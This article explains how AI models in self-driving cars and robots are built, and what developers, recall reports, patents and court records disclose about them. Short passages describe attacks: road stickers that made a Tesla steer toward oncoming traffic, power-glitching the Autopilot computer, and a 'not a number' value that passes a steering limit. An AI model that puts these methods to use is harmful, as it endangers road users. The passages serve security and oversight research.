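# Public disclosure of AI architectures in safety-critical deployed systems

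## What an AI architecture is and what disclosing it can mean

Cars, robots, aircraft and medical devices increasingly run on models trained from data instead of rules written by hand. Many of these machines are safety-critical, which means that they directly affect public safety and health and that a failure can injure or kill people. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank on transport policy, defines the term in roughly this way. The architecture of such a system is the kind of model or models in it and the way they connect to sensors, controls and safety checks. It does not include the source code or the trained weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Public disclosure of an architecture makes it available to outsiders, meaning people who have no contract with the developer and no legal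 power over it, such as riders, researchers, journalists and city officials.

Suppose a passenger in a driverless taxi wants to know what kind of model is driving. "A neural network" would be a correct answer for cars that work in very different ways. A more useful answer would explain how the car turns camera images into steering, and whether anything else in the car can override the result.

### Four designs

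Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car. In a modular system, separate components respond in sequence, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. Perception software detects and classifies the pedestrian and estimates her position and speed. Prediction software forecasts her movement over the next several seconds, planning software computes a path for the car, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can inspect the data passed between components. If the car failed to brake, they might find in the logs that the perception software had located the pedestrian correctly but the prediction software had forecast that she would stay on the pavement.

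A modular system can still contain many learned models. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes modular design as predominant and reports growing use of AI within individual modules. Fixed interfaces let engineers verify or replace one module without re-verifying the whole system. They also let errors pass from one module to the next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that later stages can amplify noise from perception.

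An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor input to a path or a control command. It can take in images of a pedestrian and output a path that slows the car, without any component having to produce the label "pedestrian". Engineers usually train such a model by imitation. They record human drivers, the network produces a path for each recorded moment, and the training procedure adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference between that path and the human's. In a modular system, engineers can instead tune perception purely for how well it finds objects, which may have little to do with how well the car drives.

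*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problems with imitating human drivers through the history of the field. The same image of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so designers began to give the network a route command as well. A car that strays slightly from what a human would have done also meets situations that are rare in the recordings, where errors can compound until it leaves its route or hits something.

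Guan and colleagues also describe the term "end-to-end" as "overloaded". In its narrow sense it covers a network that goes straight from camera to steering. Many current systems keep internal structure, such as a top-down picture of the scene or a forecast of which space other vehicles will occupy, and they count as end-to-end because their training ties all these parts to the final driving output. UniAD, a well-known research system, has identifiable parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, and it still falls in the end-to-end class. A rider who hears only "end-to-end" therefore can't tell whether the car produces any intermediate output that an investigator could read after a crash. (The survey excluded purely proprietary systems where it lacked the technical detail for a comparison, so its categories rest mostly on published research.)

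A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs physical actions, and developers usually build it on a pretrained language model. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

a_t = H(F(x | θ))

Here x is the input at time t: camera images, perhaps laser measurements, the car's own speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is the vision-language model, with trained weights θ, which combines these inputs into one internal representation. H, the action head, converts that representation into the action a_t, which can be a list of future positions, a speed and curvature over time, direct steering and brake commands, or words. Some action heads write the action out piece by piece, as a language model writes text. Others compute the numbers directly, score a set of candidate paths and pick one, or start from random noise and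 refine it into a path.

Some vision-language-action models generate the action directly, so they are also end-to-end models. Others are part of a dual system, in which the language model reasons slowly about the scene and passes guidance to a faster planner that can enforce physical limits and safety constraints. A vision-language-action model may also generate a written account of its next manoeuvre, but the car's motion may not match that account. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that compares the two while the car is driving. Robots use the same design, with the movements of an arm or a hand as the action.

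The remaining design puts a separate check around a learned planner. Engineers call its general form the Simplex architecture, and they first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers can give guarantees for, and a decision module that switches to the simpler one when it detects an unsafe action. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In that study, the software computed every position the car could reach within a short time, and the safety controller took over if that region touched an obstacle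 or the region another vehicle could reach. The switching rule is the hard part to design, because someone has to define in advance which states are safe and which are unsafe.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) gave an early example on real streets in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner on 300 hours of expert driving, added a rule-based layer that checked each planned path, and let the combined system take full control of a car in downtown San Francisco. The rule-based layer cut collisions by 95% compared with the learned planner alone.

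A check of this kind can be added to any of the other designs, so a complete answer to the rider would include both which model proposes the path and what can reject it. An example is "an end-to-end model, with a rule-based monitor that can stop the car." Even that answer leaves out a lot about the system. Guan and colleagues argue that naming a network type does not describe a driving system, because two systems built on the same type of network can differ in their inputs, outputs, training data and how their developers tested them.

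### What there is to disclose, and to whom

The rider's question is about the model type. The other two parts of the architecture are the sensor inputs (for example, cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser) and the independent safety checks.

Disclosing the software version lets readers connect a crash or a test result to the software that was running at the time, but it reveals nothing about the design. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a driver assistance regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, already defines an identification number for software relevant to a vehicle's approval.

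Disclosing training data can mean releasing the recordings themselves or only describing them, for example as the 300 hours of expert driving behind SafetyNet. Evaluation disclosure covers who tested the system, how, on what, and with what outcome. The test method affects how to interpret the result. In an open-loop test, engineers compare the model's path with what a human driver did in a recording, and the model's choices have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the sensors pick up next, so the test can expose a system that fails to recover from its own mistakes. The last item, weights and code, is the only one that would let somebody else run the system.

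Any of these can be disclosed to one recipient and withheld from another. A regulator is one such recipient. Under UN Regulation No 171, for instance, a manufacturer gives the approval authority a documentation package with access to the basic design of the system and its links to the rest of the vehicle. An independent assessor is a testing or auditing body that examines the system and reports on it. A vetted researcher is an outsider who gets access under certain conditions after passing a check. ITF describes a similar role when it recommends that "public authorities or vetted third parties" be able to verify how developers acquire and process data. Disclosure to the public covers whatever anyone can read without asking permission.

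The grid below pairs each of the seven items with each of the four recipients. Each cell gives one form the disclosure could take, whether or not any law requires it.

| Item | Regulator, in confidence | Independent assessor | Vetted researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | Design file with all components and interfaces | Design file, plus interviews with engineers | Diagram of components | Short description |
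| Sensor inputs | Specification and role of each sensor | Specification, plus inspection of a vehicle | List of sensors and their uses | List of sensors |
| Software version | Identifier and change record for every release | Identifier of the release under test | Release history | Version name and date |
| Independent safety checks | Rules, triggers and fallback behaviour | Rules and triggers, plus fault tests | Triggers and a log of interventions | Statement of what can overrule the model |
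| Training data | Sources, amounts and collection procedures | Samples for inspection | Statistics or selected samples | Summary of sources and amounts |
| Test methods and results | Full test reports | Full reports, plus repeat tests | Scenarios and detailed results | Methods, main results and name of the tester |
| Weights and code | Inspection on demand | Inspection at the developer's site | Queries to the model, without a copy | Download |

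A single item can move between columns. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asks companies to include the version of a vehicle's automation in crash reports. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim the version name as confidential business information, which is material they ask the agency to withhold as commercially sensitive. If NHTSA accepts the claim, the version name stays in the regulator's column.

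### Who is driving, and where

The disclosure rules for a car often depend on how much of the driving it does. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the NHTSA order adopts it. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the human must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some circumstances, with a human ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need that human within a limited domain, and at Level 5 the domain is unlimited.

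The important division is between Level 2 and Level 3, where automated driving systems (ADS) begin. UNECE distinguishes the two by responsibility. A Level 2 system assists the driver but never replaces them, and only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from the task. NHTSA's definition of an ADS covers a prototype even when a safety operator is behind the wheel, because the definition depends on the function the finished system is meant to perform.

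None of these definitions specifies the kind of model. Either an end-to-end network or a modular system could power a Level 2 feature or a robotaxi. A rider can learn from the level who is responsible for watching the road, but not what kind of model the car uses.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather and other conditions that a manufacturer designs a system to work in. An ODD might be the streets of a single city, by day and by night, without snow, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. Within its ODD, an ADS has to manage every reasonably foreseeable situation without further input from a driver. For Level 2 systems, UN Regulation No 171 uses the term "system boundaries" for the measurable limits within which the manufacturer designs the system to assist, and the driver has to handle everything the system cannot.

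### Self-certification, type approval and the safety case

The United States uses self-certification, one of the two main ways countries let vehicles onto the market. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets all applicable federal safety standards, and NHTSA neither approves nor certifies it. The agency does periodically test vehicles for compliance, and says it has run a testing programme since 1968.

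Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority has to certify a type of vehicle, system or component before the manufacturer can sell it. In *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, the German car industry association VDA explains that an independent test institution reports on whether the vehicle meets the requirements, and a public authority issues the approval based on that report. The authority therefore has a file on the system before the first sale. Self-certification produces no such file because it involves no application. Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level* links type approval and self-certification to two UN agreements on vehicle rules, of 1958 and 1998.

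Both methods were developed for requirements that a laboratory can test, such as braking distance. For an ADS, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a top claim. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains how each claim is then broken into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. "This taxi is acceptably safe in this district" might lead to "it yields to pedestrians at crossings", which simulation results, track tests and road records can support. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) insists that test reports be accompanied by a separate argument showing how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk. A safety case can draw on nearly every row of the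 grid, and a regulator can receive it in full while the public gets a summary or nothing.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules have two versions, one for countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, and one for type-approval countries. The draft published for comment in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Countries in the 1998 agreement each decide how much to write into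 national law. The United Nations (2026) sent out the draft regulation for type-approval countries on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

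## What companies reveal about the models in road vehicles

Most public information about the models in cars comes from the companies that build them, through blog posts, research papers, talks and release notes. These sources may describe the software in the cars or only a research model that has never been deployed. A claim counts as confirmed if someone outside the company has checked it on a deployed vehicle, or if the company made it in a legally required filing. It counts as stated if the company has made it about its deployed system but given no way to check it, and as inferred if an outsider has pieced it together from indirect evidence.

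### Waymo

In 2024, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published a model that drives from camera images alone. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, took Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, and trained it further on driving recordings until it could write out a path as text:

O_trajectory = G(T_intent, T_ego, V)

Here V is video from cameras all around the car, T_intent is a route command such as "turn left", T_ego is the car's recent positions, and G is the Gemini model. The output is a list of future positions, which other software converts into steering and acceleration. The model can also write a rationale that describes the scene, gives coordinates for important objects and names a decision, such as keeping a low speed. Hwang and colleagues found that the order of the rationale and the path made no significant difference to quality, and they suggest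 producing the path first when time is short. A rationale from such a model may therefore play no part in producing the path.

EMMA is a research model, and its developers listed three obstacles to using it on the road: it could not combine camera images with lidar or radar, closed-loop testing needed expensive simulation, and it took more computing power than conventional models. In the same year, Waymo (2024) used the name Waymo Foundation Model for a broader design that combined its driving experience with language models, and called these models its "next generation".

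Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a fuller account. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly produces a list of objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that summarise the scene. A vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. A "world decoder" takes in both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Training adjusts all these parts together, so the system is end-to-end in Guan and colleagues' broad sense, although it still produces objects and road features that an engineer can read.

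The full-size model is too big to run in a car. Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate it and puts those in the vehicles, with an onboard structure that it says mirrors the large one. It gives no size for either. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, a set of conference slides, showed the same three parts and added text prompts and the vehicle's own history to the inputs. (The slides are public, but the first one still reads "Confidential and proprietary".)

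Waymo also says that a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is "AI-based". It tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). This matters because the Simplex architecture gets its value from a simpler controller that engineers can give guarantees for. Waymo doesn't explain which parts of its layer are fixed rules and which are learned, so outsiders can't judge whether the checker might share the planner's blind spots.

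The name of another Waymo model, the Waymo World Model, causes confusion because the company has also called its foundation model a "world model". Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulations, including those of a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. It helps to train and test the driving software but does not drive the car.

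All of this is stated, but much less is confirmed, mainly in the recall reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes a fault to a change in how the deployed software predicted the intentions of other road users, which confirms that the software made such predictions. That report and NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026) of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica name the system only as "5th Generation ADS". In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the same label covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026. Waymo was still calling its foundation model "next generation" in the middle of that period, so the label doesn't identify which model a car was running.

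Connecting the model in the blog posts to Waymo's fleet requires some inference. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov, concluded that the foundation model controls Waymo's commercial cars. The December post supports that conclusion. The article also suggests that the encoder represents each object as a learned list of numbers, as in Waymo's earlier MoST paper, but presents this as a suspicion because Waymo gave few details.

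Waymo has an interest in how people read its account. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which pets died. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a head start. The technical argument for the design is that engineers can test each part separately, for instance by comparing the encoder's list of objects with what was in the scene. Ullrich and colleagues identify a limit to such testing. As prediction and planning come to depend on each other, the car can behave badly even when every value that passes between them is permissible.

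### Tesla

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, and runs a Robotaxi service. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has been the main source on how the software works. In a talk that Understanding AI quotes, he said Tesla used to have an explicit, modular system because it was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". The company then replaced it with an end-to-end network.

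In October 2025 Elluswamy explained on X how Tesla trains it. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", he wrote, as quoted by Teslarati. Gradients are the corrections that training sends back through a network, so an error in steering changes even the parts that first process the images. Elluswamy listed the inputs as seven cameras, navigation maps and the route, data on the car's motion, and sound. By his count, around two billion tokens (small units of data) go into the network and two come out, for the next steering and acceleration. According to the page for the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), the system uses no radar, lidar or high-definition maps.

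Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026. According to 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, Elluswamy had said that the network grew from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion. The report also says that the Robotaxi fleet uses the same software as v15. If so, the same network serves as driver assistance in a customer's car and as an automated driving system in a Robotaxi.

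According to release notes quoted in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), the update improves "every part of the end-to-end driving network". It includes a new vision encoder, which turns images into a representation of the road. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its Optimus robot. This implies that the network has identifiable parts, though outsiders can only infer how separate they are. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of one simple network.

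Version 15 also shows the driver Reality View, a realistic moving picture of the street. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, reports Elon Musk's explanation that a model with 1 billion parameters generates the picture as video. The display isn't evidence of what the car acted on, because a generated picture can look right when the driving network has misjudged something, or look wrong when the network has judged correctly.

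Tesla's accounts of the end-to-end network describe no counterpart to Waymo's validation layer. There may be one, but a rider has no way to know. Tesla also claims that v15 does 25 times better on critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline figure. Apart from the cars' visible behavior, this account of v15 relies entirely on Tesla's statements and inferences from them.

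### Other developers

Wayve, a British company, sells driving software to carmakers, and Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* names Nissan as a customer. Wayve describes a single network that handles the entire driving task, but its diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no explanation of what this sub-system does. A 2024 Wayve blog post mentions an "Emergency Reflex" that can take in data from additional sensors. The two may be the same.

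Nvidia has released a downloadable driving model, but it is not the one in the cars. In January 2026 the company announced Alpamayo 1, an open vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters that produces a path and a written account of its reasoning. Nvidia presented it as a teacher from which developers can train smaller models for their vehicles. The first car Nvidia linked to the project was the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver assistance software, according to Nvidia, pairs an end-to-end network with a parallel "classical" safety system. Someone who examines Alpamayo's weights is therefore studying a model related to the CLA's, and can't be sure how similar the two are.

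Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to many carmakers, has published the mathematics of one of its safety checks. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017, a set of formulas for when a car is in danger and how it must respond. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

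or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case: the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max), while the rear car accelerates at rate a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at no less than b_min. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is one second, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 56.5 metres. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 instead of 4, it falls to about 36. Anyone can check the formula, but only someone who knows the values in a particular car can say how cautious that car is.

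Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, have described their safety checks in general terms. Zoox says a collision avoidance system runs in parallel with its main driving software and can stop the vehicle. Aurora describes a planner in which learned models propose and rank possible paths, subject to fixed rules it calls invariants. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) lists both companies, along with Waymo, Mobileye and Tesla, as developers whose source code outsiders can't analyse. Reviewers have to rely on process documents, assessment reports and operating statistics instead.

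Chinese carmakers have been fairly open about model types and sizes. XPeng announced in 2025 that it was training a driving model with 72 billion parameters in its data centres and would use it to produce smaller models for its cars. Later that year it presented a second-generation vision-language-action model that goes from images to actions without first translating the scene into words. Li Auto took part in a 2024 paper by Tian, Gu and colleagues, *DriveVLM*. *DriveVLM* presents a dual system in which a vision-language model describes the scene and drafts a rough path, and a faster conventional planner refines that path. The researchers tested the system on a production vehicle. Li Auto said the vision-language model in its own 2024 dual system had 2.2 billion parameters. By March 2025 it had announced a replacement, MindVLA.

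### openpilot

Outsiders can examine openpilot much more closely. The American company comma.ai develops this Level 2 system for a small device that owners fit behind the windscreen of an ordinary car. Its source code and the driving model's weights are public, so anyone can run the network on recorded video and see what path it outputs.

In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), Chen, Tang and colleagues worked out the structure of comma.ai's network, then called Supercombo, from the released files. The network took in two consecutive camera images, an indication of any planned lane change, whether traffic drove on the left or right, and a memory of earlier moments. From these it predicted the car's path, lane lines and vehicles ahead. Comma.ai had not released the training process or most of the training data, so the researchers had to reconstruct the training. They ran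 their own trained version alongside the original in a real car and found that the two performed about equally well, which is good evidence that they had understood the design.

The independent check in openpilot is also readable. It is a separate piece of code, which comma.ai calls panda, between the driving software and the car's internal network. It limits how strongly and how quickly the software can steer, and cuts off control when the driver brakes. The check consists of ordinary written rules, so a reader can look up the exact limits for a given car model.

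Outside researchers can test the code of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in ways they cannot test Waymo's or Tesla's. Haque and colleagues had language models look for weaknesses in 161 Autoware functions, and the models found up to 76% of 46 locations that developers had fixed in the past. Three of four conventional tools found none, and the fourth found one. One type of weakness the researchers describe involves "not a number", a special value that computers produce when a calculation has no valid result. If a program reduces a steering command only when it is greater than the maximum, "not a number" will reach the steering unchanged, because the comparison is always false for that value.

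In the table, "Not disclosed" means that the company's descriptions leave the item out. Entries are the companies' own statements unless otherwise noted in the last column.

| Company | Model type | Inputs | Size | Separate safety check | What the sources describe | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Encoder, vision-language model and decoder, trained together | Cameras, lidar, radar, maps | Not disclosed | AI-based validation layer | Deployed system; EMMA is research | Prediction function only, through a recall report |
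| Tesla | One end-to-end network | Cameras, route, motion, sound | About 10 billion parameters (v15) | Not disclosed | Deployed system | Visible behaviour only |
| Wayve | One end-to-end network | Cameras, with other sensors possible | Not disclosed | "Safety expert sub-system", unexplained | Product for carmakers | None |
| Nvidia | Vision-language-action model (Alpamayo); end-to-end network (CLA) | Camera video and vehicle motion (Alpamayo) | 10 billion (Alpamayo 1); not disclosed (CLA) | Parallel classical system (CLA) | Alpamayo is a development model; the CLA is a production car | Alpamayo's weights are public |
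| Mobileye | Several learned models, with formal limits on planning | Cameras; radar and lidar in some products | Not disclosed | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Products in general | Formula is public; values in each car are not |
| Zoox | Perception, prediction and planning software | Cameras, lidar, radar, infrared, microphones | Not disclosed | Parallel collision avoidance system | Deployed system | None |
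| Aurora | Learned models that propose and rank paths | Cameras, lidar, radar | Not disclosed | Fixed rules within the planner | Deployed system | None |
| XPeng | Vision-language-action model | Cameras | 72 billion in the data centre; smaller in the car | Not disclosed | Both | None |
| Li Auto | End-to-end network with a vision-language model (2024); MindVLA since | Cameras, lidar | 2.2 billion for the 2024 vision-language model | Not disclosed | Both | None |
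| comma.ai | End-to-end network | Cameras | Anyone can count the parameters | Written limits in panda | Deployed system | Yes, by inspection and reconstruction |

### Patents, recalls, teardowns and court records

Patents describe methods in more detail than most blog posts, since an applicant has to explain an invention well enough for others to reproduce it. One Tesla application, published in 2020 with Elluswamy among the inventors, explains how to label training images using what the car recorded later. An image taken before a bend may not show where the lane goes, but images from a few seconds afterwards do, so the training system can use them to label the earlier image. The application shows that Tesla had worked out this method, but not that a particular car uses a model trained this way, because companies also patent ideas they never put into a product. Applications usually appear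 18 months after filing, and by then the software may have changed.

Recall reports, by contrast, concern vehicles on the road, and manufacturers are legally required to file them, but they describe behaviour far more than design. Waymo's school bus report is unusually informative. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, the system sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. This shows that prediction affects the decision to stay stopped, and that a change to one function can cause a fault in another. The construction zone report is much less informative. In it, Waymo attributes the problem to the system giving other freeway hazards too much priority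 "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Those two failures would involve different parts of the system, and the wording leaves both possible. In both reports, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form empty.

Two more recalls followed in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Three months earlier, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene in which the vision-language model helps. The recall coverage does not explain whether that model misread the officers, responded too late, or was overruled by another part of the system. An outsider who had read only the blog post would probably have expected the cars to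 handle such signals well.

Researchers can also take the hardware apart. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab extracted and analysed the lane recognition software in a Tesla, then used small stickers on the road surface to make the car steer towards the oncoming lane. At a conference in 2023, researchers from Berlin showed that they could get full access to Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its power supply, and read out code and user data. Such findings count as confirmed because they come from the vehicle itself, but they require rare skills and apply only to the version installed at the time.

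Courts can force a company to hand over information it would not publish. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla with Autopilot engaged killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

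The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded around the crash, but Tesla said it could not find them. As the Washington Post reported that August, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent a file about the collision to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later located the file on its servers. Lawyers could then show the jury what the software had detected before the impact.

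This evidence is better than any blog post offers, but it emerged only after someone had died and six years had passed. It also describes driver assistance software from 2019, and Tesla had adopted its end-to-end network by the time the evidence emerged. Courts can also keep evidence sealed, and companies often settle before trial, in which case the public may learn nothing.

### Why descriptions go out of date

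Developers can quickly replace the models in their vehicles through over-the-air updates, often without any visible change to the car. The Waymo release that contained the school bus fault is dated 20 August 2025. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall report on 10 December. The public could first read about the fault in that report, more than three weeks after the last vehicle was fixed.

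Updates also reach cars at different times. Faisal reports that the first customers received Tesla's v15 on 21 November 2026 and that Tesla planned a wider release in December. Until the wider release, two otherwise identical cars could run networks that differ tenfold in size, and the claim "Teslas use a 10-billion-parameter model" would be true of only one of them.

Even a dated description of a fix can mislead. In its construction zone report of July 2026, Waymo wrote that new software was better at recognizing closed areas and that every driverless vehicle had it by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had eleven more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers, and Waymo responded by taking the fleet off freeways. The original fix may have been too weak, or a later release may have undone part of it. To find out which, an outsider would need to know which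 software version each car was running and what had changed since June.

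## What can be learned about the models in robots

Robot developers often publish more about the structure of their models than carmakers do, including model sizes and control rates, which Waymo leaves out. They publish much less about how often the robots fail, or what happens when someone stands too close. The posts on Helix, the model in the humanoid robots of the Californian company Figure, are a good test case because Figure has also named a factory where the model is in use.

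### Helix, from structure to test results

In February 2025, Figure's *Helix* introduced a vision-language-action model with two parts. System 2 is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that Figure built on openly available weights. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command in words, and condenses them into one list of numbers seven to nine times a second. System 1, an 80-million-parameter network, combines that list with fresh images and outputs target positions for the head, torso, wrists and fingers 200 times a second.

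System 1 issues between 22 and 29 commands for every update from System 2. If a person reaches into the robot's workspace, System 1 may detect the hand at once, but for about a tenth of a second it still follows a goal that System 2 set before the hand appeared.

Figure trained this version of Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. A separate vision-language model processed the clips and generated an instruction that might have led to each action. Training updated both parts of Helix together, so it is an end-to-end model in the broad sense.

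Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a system that extends control to the legs and adds a third network, System 0. This network has 10 million parameters and turns System 1's targets into joint commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in simulation on over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure says System 0 makes every motion smooth, safe and stable. The network receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base but no camera images, so it can help the robot keep its balance but can't detect a child in the way.

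Neither of Figure's posts describes an independent check like the ones in the Simplex architecture, a limit on contact force, or a method for detecting people. These gaps matter more for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor, because cutting the power stops the arm, but a robot that has to balance may fall on someone when it loses power. Industrial robot standards already set limits on contact force for different parts of the human body, so a company could measure contact force in tests near people and publish the results.

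Both posts also omit failure rates. In 2025 Figure reported "systematic testing" on thousands of unfamiliar objects but gave no success rate. In 2026 it showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, in 61 consecutive actions, without giving the number of attempts. The video is compatible with very different success rates. If each action worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run would succeed in about 54% of attempts, and if each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed in about 94%.

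Figure did publish a success rate in September 2026, for Helix 2.5, a new version of its Helix model. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds there. The robots had practised the chores elsewhere but had never encountered these homes or objects. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, gives the counts from Figure's chart. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Each chore had 140 trials, and the robots succeeded in 94 for beds, 87 for towels and 56 for toys. The same network without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 35 trials.

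A robot failed if it put away only 14 of 15 toys, or if a person had to stop it for safety reasons. 华尔街见闻 does not count the safety stops separately, so the 183 failures could be almost entirely unfinished chores or include dozens of safety stops. A parent deciding whether to have the robot in the house would care far more about the safety stops than about the 56%.

The name Helix also covers quite different models. Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, while Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights and then tuned a separate version for each chore. In November 2026 Figure's CEO, Brett Adcock, announced a newer model and called it "baby AGI". In *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, Koetsier (2026) reports that its training dataset holds 37.5 million videos, but gives no details of the model's structure.

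Helix 02 is the version that Figure has tied to a working robot. According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, it controls a Figure 03 robot that sorts parts and pulls a heavy cart at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. This link is clearer than the one between Nvidia's Alpamayo and the Mercedes CLA, but it relies on Figure's own account, and Figure gives no success or safety data for the job.

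An earlier robot, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 metal parts at the same plant in 2025. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that BMW's account of that pilot mentions extra safety barriers and partitions. Some of the protection for workers came from the factory's layout, which nobody could have learned from the Helix posts. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* also describes a "sport mode" that makes the robot work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. An arm that moves 20% faster carries 44% more kinetic energy, so a contact test with the mode off would understate the risk with it on.

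### Other robots in use

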